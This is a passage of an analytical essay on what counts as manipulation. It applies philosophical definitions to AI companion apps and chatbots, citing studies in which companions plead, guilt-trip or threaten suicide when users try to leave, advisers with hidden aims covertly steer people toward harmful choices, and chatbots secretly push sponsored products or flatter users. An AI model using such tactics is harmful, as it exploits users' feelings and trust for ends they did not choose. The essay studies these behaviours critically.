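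The most effective tactic also applied the least pressure. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" attaches no penalty to leaving. It is a trick if the companion has nothing to add, and bait if it does. In another experiment, with 1,160 Americans, it worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. The researchers did not make this comparison for the needier replies, whose effect might well depend more on how long the user and the companion had been talking.

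In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges. They judged all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral reply, but only the plea, the demand for an answer and the grab by the arm made them significantly more inclined to give up the app or criticise it to others. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would therefore probably miss the tactic that keeps people longest.

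### Users with something to lose

Fifteen minutes with Jessie is a poor stand-in for the relationships some people have with AI companions. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika users were in romantic relationships with their companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, car or voice assistant, but less than a pet.

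Users who say goodbye give an app the chance to urge them to stay, and they may also be more attached to it than users who leave without saying goodbye. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), the 44% of participants who chose to say goodbye to the AI they had been talking to reported substantially more distress at the separation than the rest. If this holds for commercial apps, needy replies to goodbyes mostly reach the people most susceptible to them.

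Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested a more final goodbye. In November 2025 they told characters in five companion apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's asked "Why would you do that?", and Replika's asked what was making them cancel. HiWaifu's tried to make them feel a little guilty but let them go, while Paradot produced only a picture of the character with a blank expression. These were single replies, so they do not show how often each app responds this way. Rauh and colleagues also noticed that characters often claimed a bond with the user almost from the start, which gave them a pretext for sounding hurt when the user wanted to leave.

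Long-term users describe stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him, and expressed disbelief when she swore that she did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that he might stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up reassuring it. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued. She used up her free messages winning him back, then had to pay for more.

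The most extreme case concerns a 21-year-old woman who wanted to leave a Character.AI companion because it had become possessive. It told her that it would kill itself if she left. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a novel, so the threat may have come from that description rather than from anything the company did to retain users. The threat still frightened her, and she said she was afraid to try another AI relationship. The study is small, and some participants had already posted about their relationships online, so it shows that such cases occur but not how common they are.

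### Whether simulated distress is pressure or trickery

When an AI companion begs a user to stay, it usually both tricks and pressures her. If she wrongly believes that it will suffer when she logs off, her guilt is misplaced. This belief also makes it harder for her to leave, because she thinks she would be hurting someone. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) gives the example of a companion that refers to "the love that we shared", which similarly suggests that the user would be letting down someone who loves her.

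Not all users believe this, however. One man whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed said he knew that his companion was virtual, but still felt that she existed. It isn't irrational to have feelings for a character one knows to be unreal, since people cry at films. But film characters don't beg viewers to stay in the cinema. When a companion begs a user to stay, it turns the user's feelings into a reason not to leave, even if the user knows that nobody will be hurt. Machines expressed needs before AI companions existed. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, traces the idea to the Tamagotchi, a toy pet from the 1990s that its owner had to feed.

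The woman whose companion threatened suicide also knew that he was not a real person. The threat upset her because suicide is a frightening subject, so it put pressure on her without giving her a false belief. The woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her also lost something real, because she could not talk to him until she had made up with him. This is close to the withdrawal of contact that Kenton and colleagues gave as an example, and it works whether or not she thinks he has feelings.

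Loneliness can make it hard to leave a companion, whatever the companion says. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), apparently based on the same group of users, describes people who broke off the relationship and went back because they were lonely. One of them compared it to taking drugs. Leaving a good friend is painful too, and we wouldn't call the friend manipulative for being good company. Loneliness becomes pressure only when the app uses it as a threat, for example by having the companion tell a lonely user that nobody else understands her.

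*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, recommends that designers make sure the AI does not express jealousy, abandonment, neediness or distress when someone leaves. This would remove the pressure in those messages whatever users believe about the companion, though they may still feel lonely afterwards. Telling users that a companion has no feelings might correct a false belief, but it would do little for those who already know this and still feel pressure to stay.

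## Serving the manipulator's interests over the target's

A company often stands to make money when its AI companions beg users not to leave. People often think of manipulation this way, as something one person does to another for selfish reasons. This idea combines four claims: the manipulator gains, the target loses, the manipulator disregards the target's interests, and the outcome is much better for the manipulator than for the target.

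### Honest sellers and kind manipulators

Both manipulators and honest salesmen may gain from influencing people. Suppose a woman with a bad back asks a salesman which mattress to buy. He truthfully tells her that the Alba would suit her best and that he earns a commission on it. He profits from her purchase, but he has persuaded her rationally. Barnhill's bakery also profits from the smell of its cookies without manipulating anyone.

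If the salesman is honestly mistaken and the mattress makes her back worse, he has gained and she has lost, but he has only given her bad advice. He may tell the truth only because the shop sacks staff who mislead customers, and not care about her back. His commission may be large and the Alba only slightly better than the mattress she would otherwise have bought, so he gains much more from the sale than she does. None of this makes him a manipulator, and even all four claims together are not enough. A robber gains, his victim loses, he ignores her interests and the outcome is lopsided, but he influences her by coercion rather than manipulation.

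Manipulation can also occur when all four claims are false. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is having second thoughts. Irving keeps her to her decision by making her ashamed of those thoughts, although he thinks she has nothing to be ashamed of. He has manipulated her, even though he gains nothing, she is safer, he acts out of concern for her, and she gets nearly all the benefit. Manipulation is paternalistic when the manipulator means it to benefit the target, as Irving does.

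Some definitions nevertheless require an imbalance. Ienca's *On artificial intelligence and manipulation* (2023) lists asymmetry of outcome as one of four requirements, alongside intentionality, non-transparency and violation of autonomy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, also uses the phrase "asymmetry of outcomes". If the asymmetry has to favour the manipulator, Irving has not manipulated Tonya. The requirement would exclude very little if it were enough that he got the outcome he wanted that evening and she did not. A friend who used good arguments to talk her out of going back would also have got his way.

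A regulator who mainly wants to stop companies exploiting their customers might accept a definition that leaves Irving out. But under that definition, a health ministry's chatbot could trick people into eating vegetables and not count as manipulating them, provided that the vegetables did them good and the ministry gained nothing.

### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Barnhill's definition refers to the target's interests but doesn't require that the target lose anything. In her 2014 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, a manipulator makes the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideal in a way that is "typically not in her self-interest" or is probably against her interests in the particular situation.

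In an earlier draft, Barnhill explains why she added this clause, using several explicitly fictional cases about President George W. Bush. In one, his adviser Karl Rove tells him that approving torture and invading Iraq would make him look tough and get him re-elected. Bush wants to be re-elected, so he agrees. Rove knows this is a terrible reason to invade a country, so Bush falls short of ideals that Rove himself accepts. But Barnhill thinks Rove has only given him information and advice. In another case, Vice President Dick Cheney gets Bush to make the same decisions by flattering his self-image as a man with the courage to make tough choices. Barnhill counts this as manipulation.

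Barnhill rejects the idea that the difference is that manipulation stops people from acting in their own best interests. In one example, a stubborn patient won't take his heart medicine. A nurse asks him flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?", and he smiles and takes it. She has manipulated him, although the medicine is good for him. The definition still covers this case because it includes the word "typically", and giving in to flirtation may usually be unwise even if it helped this patient.

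Barnhill added the words about the present context because of a case in which Rove is secretly working for Bush's opponent. Bush, a Yale graduate, feels an intense rivalry with Princeton graduates, which normally helps him by making him try harder. Rove reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton, hoping that Bush will show his malice in a debate and lose votes. Rove has manipulated Bush by encouraging a motive that usually serves him well.

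One difficulty is that what typically happens depends on how we describe the case. Doing something because someone flirted with you may often turn out badly, but a patient who takes prescribed medicine because a nurse charmed him usually benefits. Barnhill also puts her view in terms of weaknesses, meaning traits that make people likely to fall short of ideals in ways that are typically bad for them. This suggests looking at the patient's general susceptibility to charm rather than at what he did this time. That helps, but he might have spent years in hospital, where charming nurses were nearly always right, and then his susceptibility may typically have been good for him.

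### Harm and use as a means

The most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it harms people. It helps abusive partners keep control, manipulative advertising costs people money, and systematic political manipulation may weaken democracy. But if harm were the only thing wrong with manipulation, there would be no objection to manipulating people for their own good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes most people find implausible. Showing that a nudge makes people healthier, for example, does not settle whether it wrongs them. Harm can still make manipulation worse.

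Other philosophers draw on Kant's principle that it is wrong to treat people merely as means. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". If a bad reason moves the target better than a good one, a manipulator will use the bad one. This applies to Irving as much as to a swindler, since he made Tonya ashamed expecting it to work. But the entry warns against following Kant too closely, because his idea of a rational person seems so intellectual that respecting people might rule out any appeal to their emotions.

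Massimo Renzo specifies that manipulators use the target's own ability to act for reasons. Their plan depends on her reaching the result they want through her own deliberation. Paternalistic manipulation seems to be a problem for this view, since Irving pursues Tonya's good, not his own. Renzo replies that a paternalistic manipulator makes the target's happiness his goal but still imposes that goal on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

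The reply is convincing when a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that will improve her career options, because the student never chose that goal. It is less convincing for Tonya, because she had already decided to leave and Irving could say that he only held her to that decision. But people may change their minds, and Irving judged for Tonya whether going back would be a change of mind or a moment of weakness, when that judgment was hers to make.

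If Renzo is right, manipulators always serve their own ends but not always their own interests, because what they are trying to bring about may be another person's good. Honest persuaders have ends too, but they let the target judge whether to share them. On this view, self-interest is a common motive for manipulation but not what makes it wrong.

### AI advisers with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an AI adviser secretly works against the person it is advising. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or personal problems. Each decision had four options, one that the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. The harmful purchases included products that did not exist and products far beyond what the buyer needed. The harmful responses to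 personal problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. One tried to help them. Another had a hidden aim and instructions to influence them covertly. The third had the same aim and instructions, plus a list of established psychological tactics. In decisions about money, people switched to a harmful option 61.4% of the time after talking to the agent with only a hidden aim, and 59.6% after talking to the one with tactics as well. The paper's results section gives 28.3% for the helpful agent and its abstract gives 35.8%, but the gap is large either way. In decisions about personal problems, the figures were 42.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim, 41.5% for the one with tactics and 12.8% for the helpful agent. The helpful agent also led people to switch to the best option about 30% of the time. The agent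 with only a hidden aim did so in 5.3% of decisions about money and 11.7% of those about personal problems.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, because adding the list of tactics made little difference. This is true in the sense that the agent didn't need to be taught how to manipulate. But even without the list, it had instructions to steer people covertly, and a language model can generate tactics such as charm or distraction without being given them. So the experiment doesn't show that an AI with a selfish aim would manipulate people without such instructions.

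Most participants didn't realise that the agents were working against them. In decisions about personal problems, 86.4% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden aim found it helpful, compared with 87.1% for the helpful agent. For decisions about money, the figures were 86.8% and 97.5%. The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody lost anything, and the researchers judged what would have counted as a loss. That judgment is fairly safe for choosing a product that doesn't exist, but more debatable for venting, which some people would say does them good.

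*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful hidden aims with prosocial ones. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, the model had a harmful aim, such as making the person emotionally dependent on it or steering them towards sponsored products. In others, it had a prosocial aim, such as encouraging them to seek support from other people or pointing out cheaper alternatives. The researchers gave the model manipulative tactics in both cases. A control group talked to a model with no hidden aim.

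When the aim was harmful, people's beliefs moved about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction. When the aim was prosocial, they moved slightly the other way, by 2.8 or 0.4 points depending on whether the model had a personal profile of the participant. Neither shift was distinguishable from zero. In the control group, the average shift was about 1.4 points. The profile made no significant difference to how well the manipulation worked.

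Shen and colleagues infer that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. But they also suggest a simpler explanation for the difference in results: many people already agreed with the prosocial message, so they had little room to agree more. People who doubt that a chatbot can replace their friends, for example, have a lot of room to change their minds. If so, the difference reflects people's initial views and doesn't show that selfish manipulators are more persuasive.

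The prosocial conversations also resemble what Irving did for Tonya. Human annotators scored conversations with a hidden aim as clearly more manipulative than those without one, even when the aim was prosocial. They were rating how the model talked to people, and its methods didn't look honest to them just because the aim was good. The sample was too small to show much about how people in general use the word "manipulation".

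### Sponsored books and flights

Advertising gives companies a strong incentive to have a chatbot put someone else's interests before the user's. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so random choices would have landed on a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

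| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first but describing all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
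| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. Talking to a chatbot alone made little difference to what people chose, but a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books had a large effect. The warning and labels reduced this effect by 5.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Telling the chatbot to hide what it was doing reduced its influence much more, because it praised the sponsored books less strongly and described the others more fairly.

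The sponsor clearly gains, but the readers' loss is less clear. To measure how much readers valued the book they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in its place. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, which the researchers take as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. They then revealed which books they had sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by only 1.2 percentage points among search engine users, but by about 5 points in each group whose chatbot had promoted books. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, but only about a third of people had kept their book at first, so roughly one in seven of those had changed their minds.

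The dollar shows what people thought of the book they chose, but not whether they would have preferred another one. Because the researchers sponsored books at random, the sponsored ones would on average have suited readers no better than the rest. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added warnings about the others or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, but the chatbots seem to have succeeded mostly by making the other books less appealing. A reader may enjoy the sponsored book and never find out that she would have preferred one the chatbot made sound dull.

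Losses are easier to see when they involve money. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after gentle encouragement. If the flights are otherwise similar, a traveller who follows this advice is worse off. The paper also found that a simple defence, a short request for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten openly available models.

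### Flattery that users enjoy

Flattery makes the target's interests much harder to identify, because she may enjoy it and seek more of it. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that she behaved reasonably in a quarrel when she did not. She may feel better that evening and be less willing to apologise the next day. The chatbot has served her interests if they consist in feeling good, but it may have harmed her if they consist in what she would want with a clear view of the quarrel. She might also have wanted comfort rather than a verdict, and we do not usually call a friend manipulative for offering comfort.

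Asking the target whether the chatbot helped her doesn't settle whether it did, because its flattery may have shaped her answer. In Sabour and colleagues' study, most people whom manipulative agents had steered towards harmful options said the agents were helpful. It seems better to ask her again once she knows what the chatbot was doing, as Salvi and colleagues did with their readers. But this test is imperfect too, because a reader who gives up her book on learning that someone sponsored it may still think she would enjoy it, and be reacting to her resentment at being steered.

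Flattering advice can also do people good. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more flattering.

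Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's first leaning than against it, but it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that it would push people further in the direction they already favoured. In tasks with a correct answer, it also made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts the chatbot provides.

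The extra flattery weakened this effect. It also made people enjoy the chatbot less and find it less useful, so a company that keeps making its chatbot more flattering may not be giving users what they want. Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already be close to the level of flattery users like best.

Accuracy is a reasonable measure of people's interests when they are forecasting the stock market, but many of the tasks had no correct answer. In one, people decided how much of a sum of money to give away. If a chatbot persuades a generous person to keep more of it, she ends up richer, but she may have cared more about being generous than about the money.

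## Whether the four features add up to a definition

Each of the four features is missing from some clear cases of manipulation, so none can define it alone. A definition could still combine them, for example by requiring all four or accepting any one. The easiest way to compare such rules is to try them on a mixed set of cases.

### Twelve cases and three rules

The table below lists seven cases that most people would probably call manipulation and five that they would not. Here, an influence counts as bypassing reason if it works through something that is not a good reason for what the target does, or if it makes the target worse at weighing reasons. It counts as self-serving if it benefits the influencer and leaves the target worse off. Covertness has its own column because some tricks are not hidden.

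| Case | Manipulation? | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Covertness | Pressure | Self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago turns Othello against Desdemona | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Jones, a sceptic, quotes Scripture to religious voters | Yes | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Dr Rasmussin quotes the death rate to put Ms Jackson off a treatment | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Mike makes Janice feel guilty about her holiday | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
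| Hansel sulks until an unsentimental Gretel gives up her choice of restaurant | Yes | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| A doctor's displeasure gets a patient to take a drug | Yes | – | – | – | ✓ | – |
| A nurse flirts with a patient so that he takes his medicine | Yes | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| A candidate wears a smart suit to an interview | No | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| A robber demands a wallet at gunpoint | No | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
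| A tenant threatens to move out unless her landlord repairs the boiler | No | – | – | – | ✓ | – |
| A photograph of a diseased lung frightens a smoker | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| A salesman honestly recommends the mattress that suits a customer best | No | – | – | – | – | – |

If any one of bypassing, trickery, pressure and self-serving aims is enough to make influence manipulative, the rule correctly includes all seven cases of manipulation but wrongly includes three others: the suit, the robbery and the tenant's threat. If all four features are required, none of the twelve cases qualifies, so the rule misclassifies seven. If at least two are required, it misclassifies only the doctor and the nurse. Counting covertness as a fifth feature would change none of these totals.

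Any rule based only on these marks will make at least two mistakes. The nurse has the same marks as the candidate, and the doctor has the same marks as the tenant, but only the nurse and the doctor are manipulating anyone. The rule must treat both cases in each pair alike, so it will be wrong about one case in each pair. Unless some of the marks or verdicts are mistaken, something besides the four features must explain why the verdicts differ within each pair.

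Several of the marks are disputable. The robber gets no mark for pressure only because pressure, as defined here, excludes coercion. The tenant gains a repair at her landlord's expense, although he owed it anyway. The suit may give the interviewer an unfounded impression, which would be a mild trick. If we changed all three marks, the rule requiring two features would make five mistakes instead of two. On the other hand, the nurse's remark about having to beg might put a little pressure on her patient, and intimidation might keep the doctor's patient from thinking clearly. If we changed only those two marks, the rule would make no mistakes.

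The other rules are less sensitive. If Mike were mainly sparing himself worry, his guilt trip would have all four features, and the strictest rule would make six mistakes instead of seven. If every appeal to fear bypassed reason, the photograph would have one feature, and the most lenient rule would make four mistakes instead of three. The totals also depend on the choice of cases. Philosophers invented many of them as counterexamples to one another's definitions, so a rule might do better on everyday examples. The surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate is not in the table because people disagree about whether she is manipulating her patient.

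### Disjunctive definitions

A disjunctive definition is met when any one of several conditions holds. Rudinow's has two conditions, deception and playing on a supposed weakness, and it classifies the cases in the table better than the rule that accepts any of the four features. It excludes the tenant, and also the robber, because wanting to stay alive is not a weakness. It includes the nurse, because her patient is susceptible to charm. It may still wrongly include the suit, if interviewers have a weakness for good tailoring, and it wrongly excludes Hansel if he knows that Gretel is unsentimental.

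The usual objection to definitions that join the features with "or" is that they do not explain why people use one word for such different things. Noggle asked in *Manipulative Actions* what, if anything, unites tempting, lying, conditioning and playing on emotions, and these definitions do not answer that question. One possible reply is that nothing unites them. The word "jade", for example, is useful even though it names two different minerals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that manipulation might similarly come in two unrelated forms, but recommends looking hard for a common element before concluding that it does.

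The lack of unity matters less to someone who mainly wants to detect manipulation. Kenton and colleagues wrote their 2021 definition for language agents, AI systems that act only by producing text. Under this definition, an agent's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the agent, for any of three reasons: the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation, it gave them a faulty mental state, or the agent put them under pressure.

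The requirement that the agent benefit resembles the idea that manipulation is self-serving, but it is weaker, since the person need not lose anything. It is also easier to check in a machine than in a human. Developers train an AI system towards an objective, and the system benefits, in this sense, when a person's response scores well on that objective. Kenton and colleagues included the requirement to separate manipulation that training encourages from random errors. Kindly meant manipulation could still meet the requirement. If developers rewarded a chatbot whenever patients took their medicine, and it learned to flirt with them, it would benefit each time a patient gave in.

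Kenton and colleagues raise the objection that their own definition may be "too wide-ranging". It seems to cover a sad story that plays on the reader's emotions, a joke that depends on a brief misunderstanding, and a plot twist. They reply that some of these might not count if the system made clear it was providing entertainment. More generally, they would rather know about all such behaviour, including the harmless kinds, and decide afterwards what to do about it.

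That reply is reasonable for a first search, where a false alarm does little harm, but less so for a rule about what a chatbot may say. Klenk compares definitions to searchlights, which bring some things into view and leave others in the dark. He distinguishes two standards for choosing one. By the narrow standard, a definition of manipulation is good if it captures all and only the cases of manipulation. By the broad standard, the practical and moral effects of using it also matter. A definition that treats every joke as suspect fails the narrow standard, but might still pass the broad one if it were used only to select conversations for someone to read.

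### Greenspan's hybrid

Patricia Greenspan wrote in 2003 that manipulation seems to "have a foot in both" coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests reading this as a definition that requires elements of both pressure and deception. The two often occur together. Someone who tells a friend that everybody will despise her choice is applying peer pressure, and is also deceiving her if most people would not care.

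However, requiring both trickery and pressure is too strict. In the table, only Mike's guilt trip has both, so the rule would miss the other six cases of manipulation. Jones puts no pressure on his voters, and Hansel does not trick Gretel. A defender could reply that Greenspan was describing typical manipulation, and her cautious use of "seem" allows this reading. But then we learn little from the hybrid about atypical cases.

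It is also unclear how an influence could mix persuasion with coercion or deception. Sapir Handelman, who places manipulation in a space with several dimensions instead of on a single line of increasing pressure, called it a "weird mixture" of all three. Cohen objects that this leaves the important questions open, such as whether the share of one ingredient can be zero and whether more of one means less of another. Persuasion supplies information and deception conceals it, so we need to explain how an influence can be partly each. One answer is that a single speech can contain both a sound argument and a misleading one, but such a speech is a sequence of different influences, not a new kind of influence.

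### Noggle's Mistake Account

The most developed attempt to find something that trickery and pressure have in common is the Mistake Account, which Noggle defends in *Manipulation* (2025). He argues that all ordinary manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is the faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind that the target adopts. Pressure is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't have to trick anyone.

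Noggle's solution contrasts manipulative pressure with incentives strong enough to make going along sensible. One person can make an action so rewarding that it becomes another's best option, or make the consequences of refusing so bad that the action becomes the least bad option. Manipulative pressure, according to Noggle, is too weak to do either. It succeeds only because people sometimes do what they themselves judge to be worse, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. A father might be convinced that putting up with a few more days of nagging would be better than buying his son a phone, and buy the phone anyway.

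The Mistake Account explains one difference that the four features could not. Once the tenant has made her threat, repairing the boiler is the landlord's best option, so he makes no mistake in doing it. The doctor's patient does make a mistake if she takes the drug while still thinking that she ought to refuse. But she may instead have decided, reasonably, that a good relationship with her doctor is worth taking a few pills. The Mistake Account would then imply that the doctor did not manipulate her. The same problem arises with Gretel, who also judged that it was better to give in.

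Cohen presses this objection with an example in which a couple disagree about going on a camping trip. The partner who wants to go calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The reluctant partner now rightly judges that disappointing them would be worse than going. She has made no mistake, but her partner has plainly manoeuvred her. Noggle could reply that her partner manipulated the situation and not her mind, much as Smith manipulated the admitting officer by arriving with the police. Cohen thinks the distinction between the two kinds of manipulation is too unclear for this reply to work. He seems to be right about this example, because the manoeuvre depends on her concern for the children's feelings as much as on the change in her options.

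In another of Cohen's cases, someone keeps wavering between two options, although everyone can see that she prefers the first and will eventually choose it. A friend worried that she will miss her chance badgers her until she shouts that she will take it. She ends up with the right option, so it is hard to say that she acted against her better judgment. Noggle has a better answer here because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he thinks his account could also be put in terms of tracking reasons. Someone who chooses the right option out of irritation is not responding to the reasons for it.

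Trickery raises problems too. In an example of Cohen's, a passer-by asks a grumpy man whether the street leads to the market. He knows that it does, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. The passer-by now has a false belief, so on the Mistake Account the grumpy man has manipulated her. Cohen denies this, because the man has given no thought to how her mind works and has no plan for her beyond getting her to go away. In the table, his lie would get the same marks as Jones's Scripture quotations, because it is a hidden trick that spares him trouble and leaves her worse off. If Cohen is right, the lie and the quotations are a third pair that the features cannot separate. Noggle can insist that all lies are manipulative, and ordinary usage is probably too loose to prove him wrong.

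### Manipulation as a cluster concept

In 1995, Felicia Ackerman proposed giving up the search for a definition. She connected manipulation with features including inhibited deliberation, deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and unethical conduct, and argued that no single feature is necessary or sufficient. She called this "combinatorial vagueness" because it is vague which combinations of features count as manipulation.

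Cohen has developed a more detailed view of this kind. A cluster concept applies to things because of their overall resemblance to clear cases, in the way that members of a family can look alike without all having the same nose. In a later chapter of his book, Cohen's *Manipulation* (2025) lists ten criteria. Two concern the influencer's intention, namely what kind it is and how intense. The others are:

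- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little people would expect such influence in the situation

An influence that meets more of the criteria is closer to a typical case of manipulation. In Cohen's view, a metaphor he calls mechanification connects the criteria. To see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a machine.

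The ten criteria include versions of bypassing, hiddenness and self-serving aims, but pressure is not listed separately. The additional criteria help distinguish the pairs that the table could not separate. Interviewers expect candidates to dress well and landlords expect tenants to bargain, but patients do not expect nurses to flirt with them over their medicine. The nurse has also worked out what this particular man finds hard to resist. Jones has studied his voters carefully, whereas the grumpy man has not studied the passer-by at all.

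A critic might say that such a flexible list can support any verdict. Cohen holds that people perceive manipulation, and that their perception determines which combinations of the criteria count. He offers no formula for combining them. If two people perceived the same chatbot message differently, they would seem to have no further test to settle the disagreement.

Cohen replies that definitions depend on the same kind of perception. In one example, David wants to go out with a friend of Dina's, who will probably come to a party if Dina does. He truthfully tells Dina that she would meet people there who could help her career. If she had asked him whether to go, he has merely given her a good answer, but if he sought her out, knowing that she was attracted to him, it looks like manipulation. His advice is equally sound and his motive is the same in both versions, so a definition that mentions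 only reasons and motives cannot distinguish them. Anyone applying it must already understand why it matters who started the conversation.

Cohen makes a similar argument about process and outcome. A speaker is being manipulative if he presents a flawless proof expecting his listener to get lost and be too embarrassed to admit it. Conversely, a teacher may have to start with a simplified account that is strictly false so that students can understand the true one later, and few people would call that manipulation.

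These examples show that applying a definition takes judgment, which is also why the marks in the table were so easy to change. A definition can still be useful. Judges need judgment to apply the definition of theft, but it helps them know what to look for and gives them a way to argue when they disagree. Cohen's ten criteria also help people know what to look for, and perhaps give them some way to argue. The disagreement will continue in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. In a *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced that Noggle and Cohen will each respond to the other's account in a September 2026 issue, and that comments from four other philosophers will follow in March 2027.

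### How people rate techniques of influence

If people recognise manipulation by perceiving it, it matters how far their perceptions agree. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, compiled 42 techniques of influence from earlier research, dropped two that pilot participants had found unclear, and asked 164 people in Britain to rate the rest. Participants imagined someone trying to talk them into something that would benefit that person, such as handing over money, working for free or stealing from an employer.

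They placed each technique on a scale from 1 to 7, on which 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. They also rated how harmful the technique was, how well it would work on them, how much choice they would have and how easily they could detect the speaker's intentions. The researchers reversed the last two ratings, so that high numbers mean little choice and hidden intentions. Some of the average ratings were:

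| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harm | Effectiveness | Lack of choice | Covertness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving logical reasons | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Compliments and flattery | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Emotional plea | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Making someone feel guilty | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
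| Peer pressure | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Threats | 6.6 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

Muir and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts similar ratings into groups. Two groups fitted the data best. The researchers called them persuasion and manipulative-coercion, because manipulation did not form a group of its own. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to persuasion and twelve to manipulative-coercion. The other ten, which included emotional pleas, promises of rewards and appeals to social norms, did not clearly belong to either. People also disagreed about techniques that belonged mainly to one group. Guilt trips, for example, belonged mainly to manipulative-coercion, but 30 of the 160 guilt-trip ratings that the researchers sorted fell into the persuasion group.

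The two groups differed in harm and covertness but not in effectiveness or choice. Average harm was 2.2 in the persuasion group and 4.9 in the other. Average covertness was 4.1 in the persuasion group and 2.5 in the other, so people thought that the persuasive techniques hid the speaker's intentions more. Muir and colleagues had predicted the reverse, which is also what we would expect if manipulation were hidden influence.

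This result is weaker evidence against the hidden influence view than it appears. The list contained no outright lying or gaslighting, so the techniques near the manipulative end were mostly kinds of pressure, which are hard to miss. The scale also placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Anyone who thought of manipulation as more hidden than either couldn't express that view, and the researchers used positions on this scale to form the groups.

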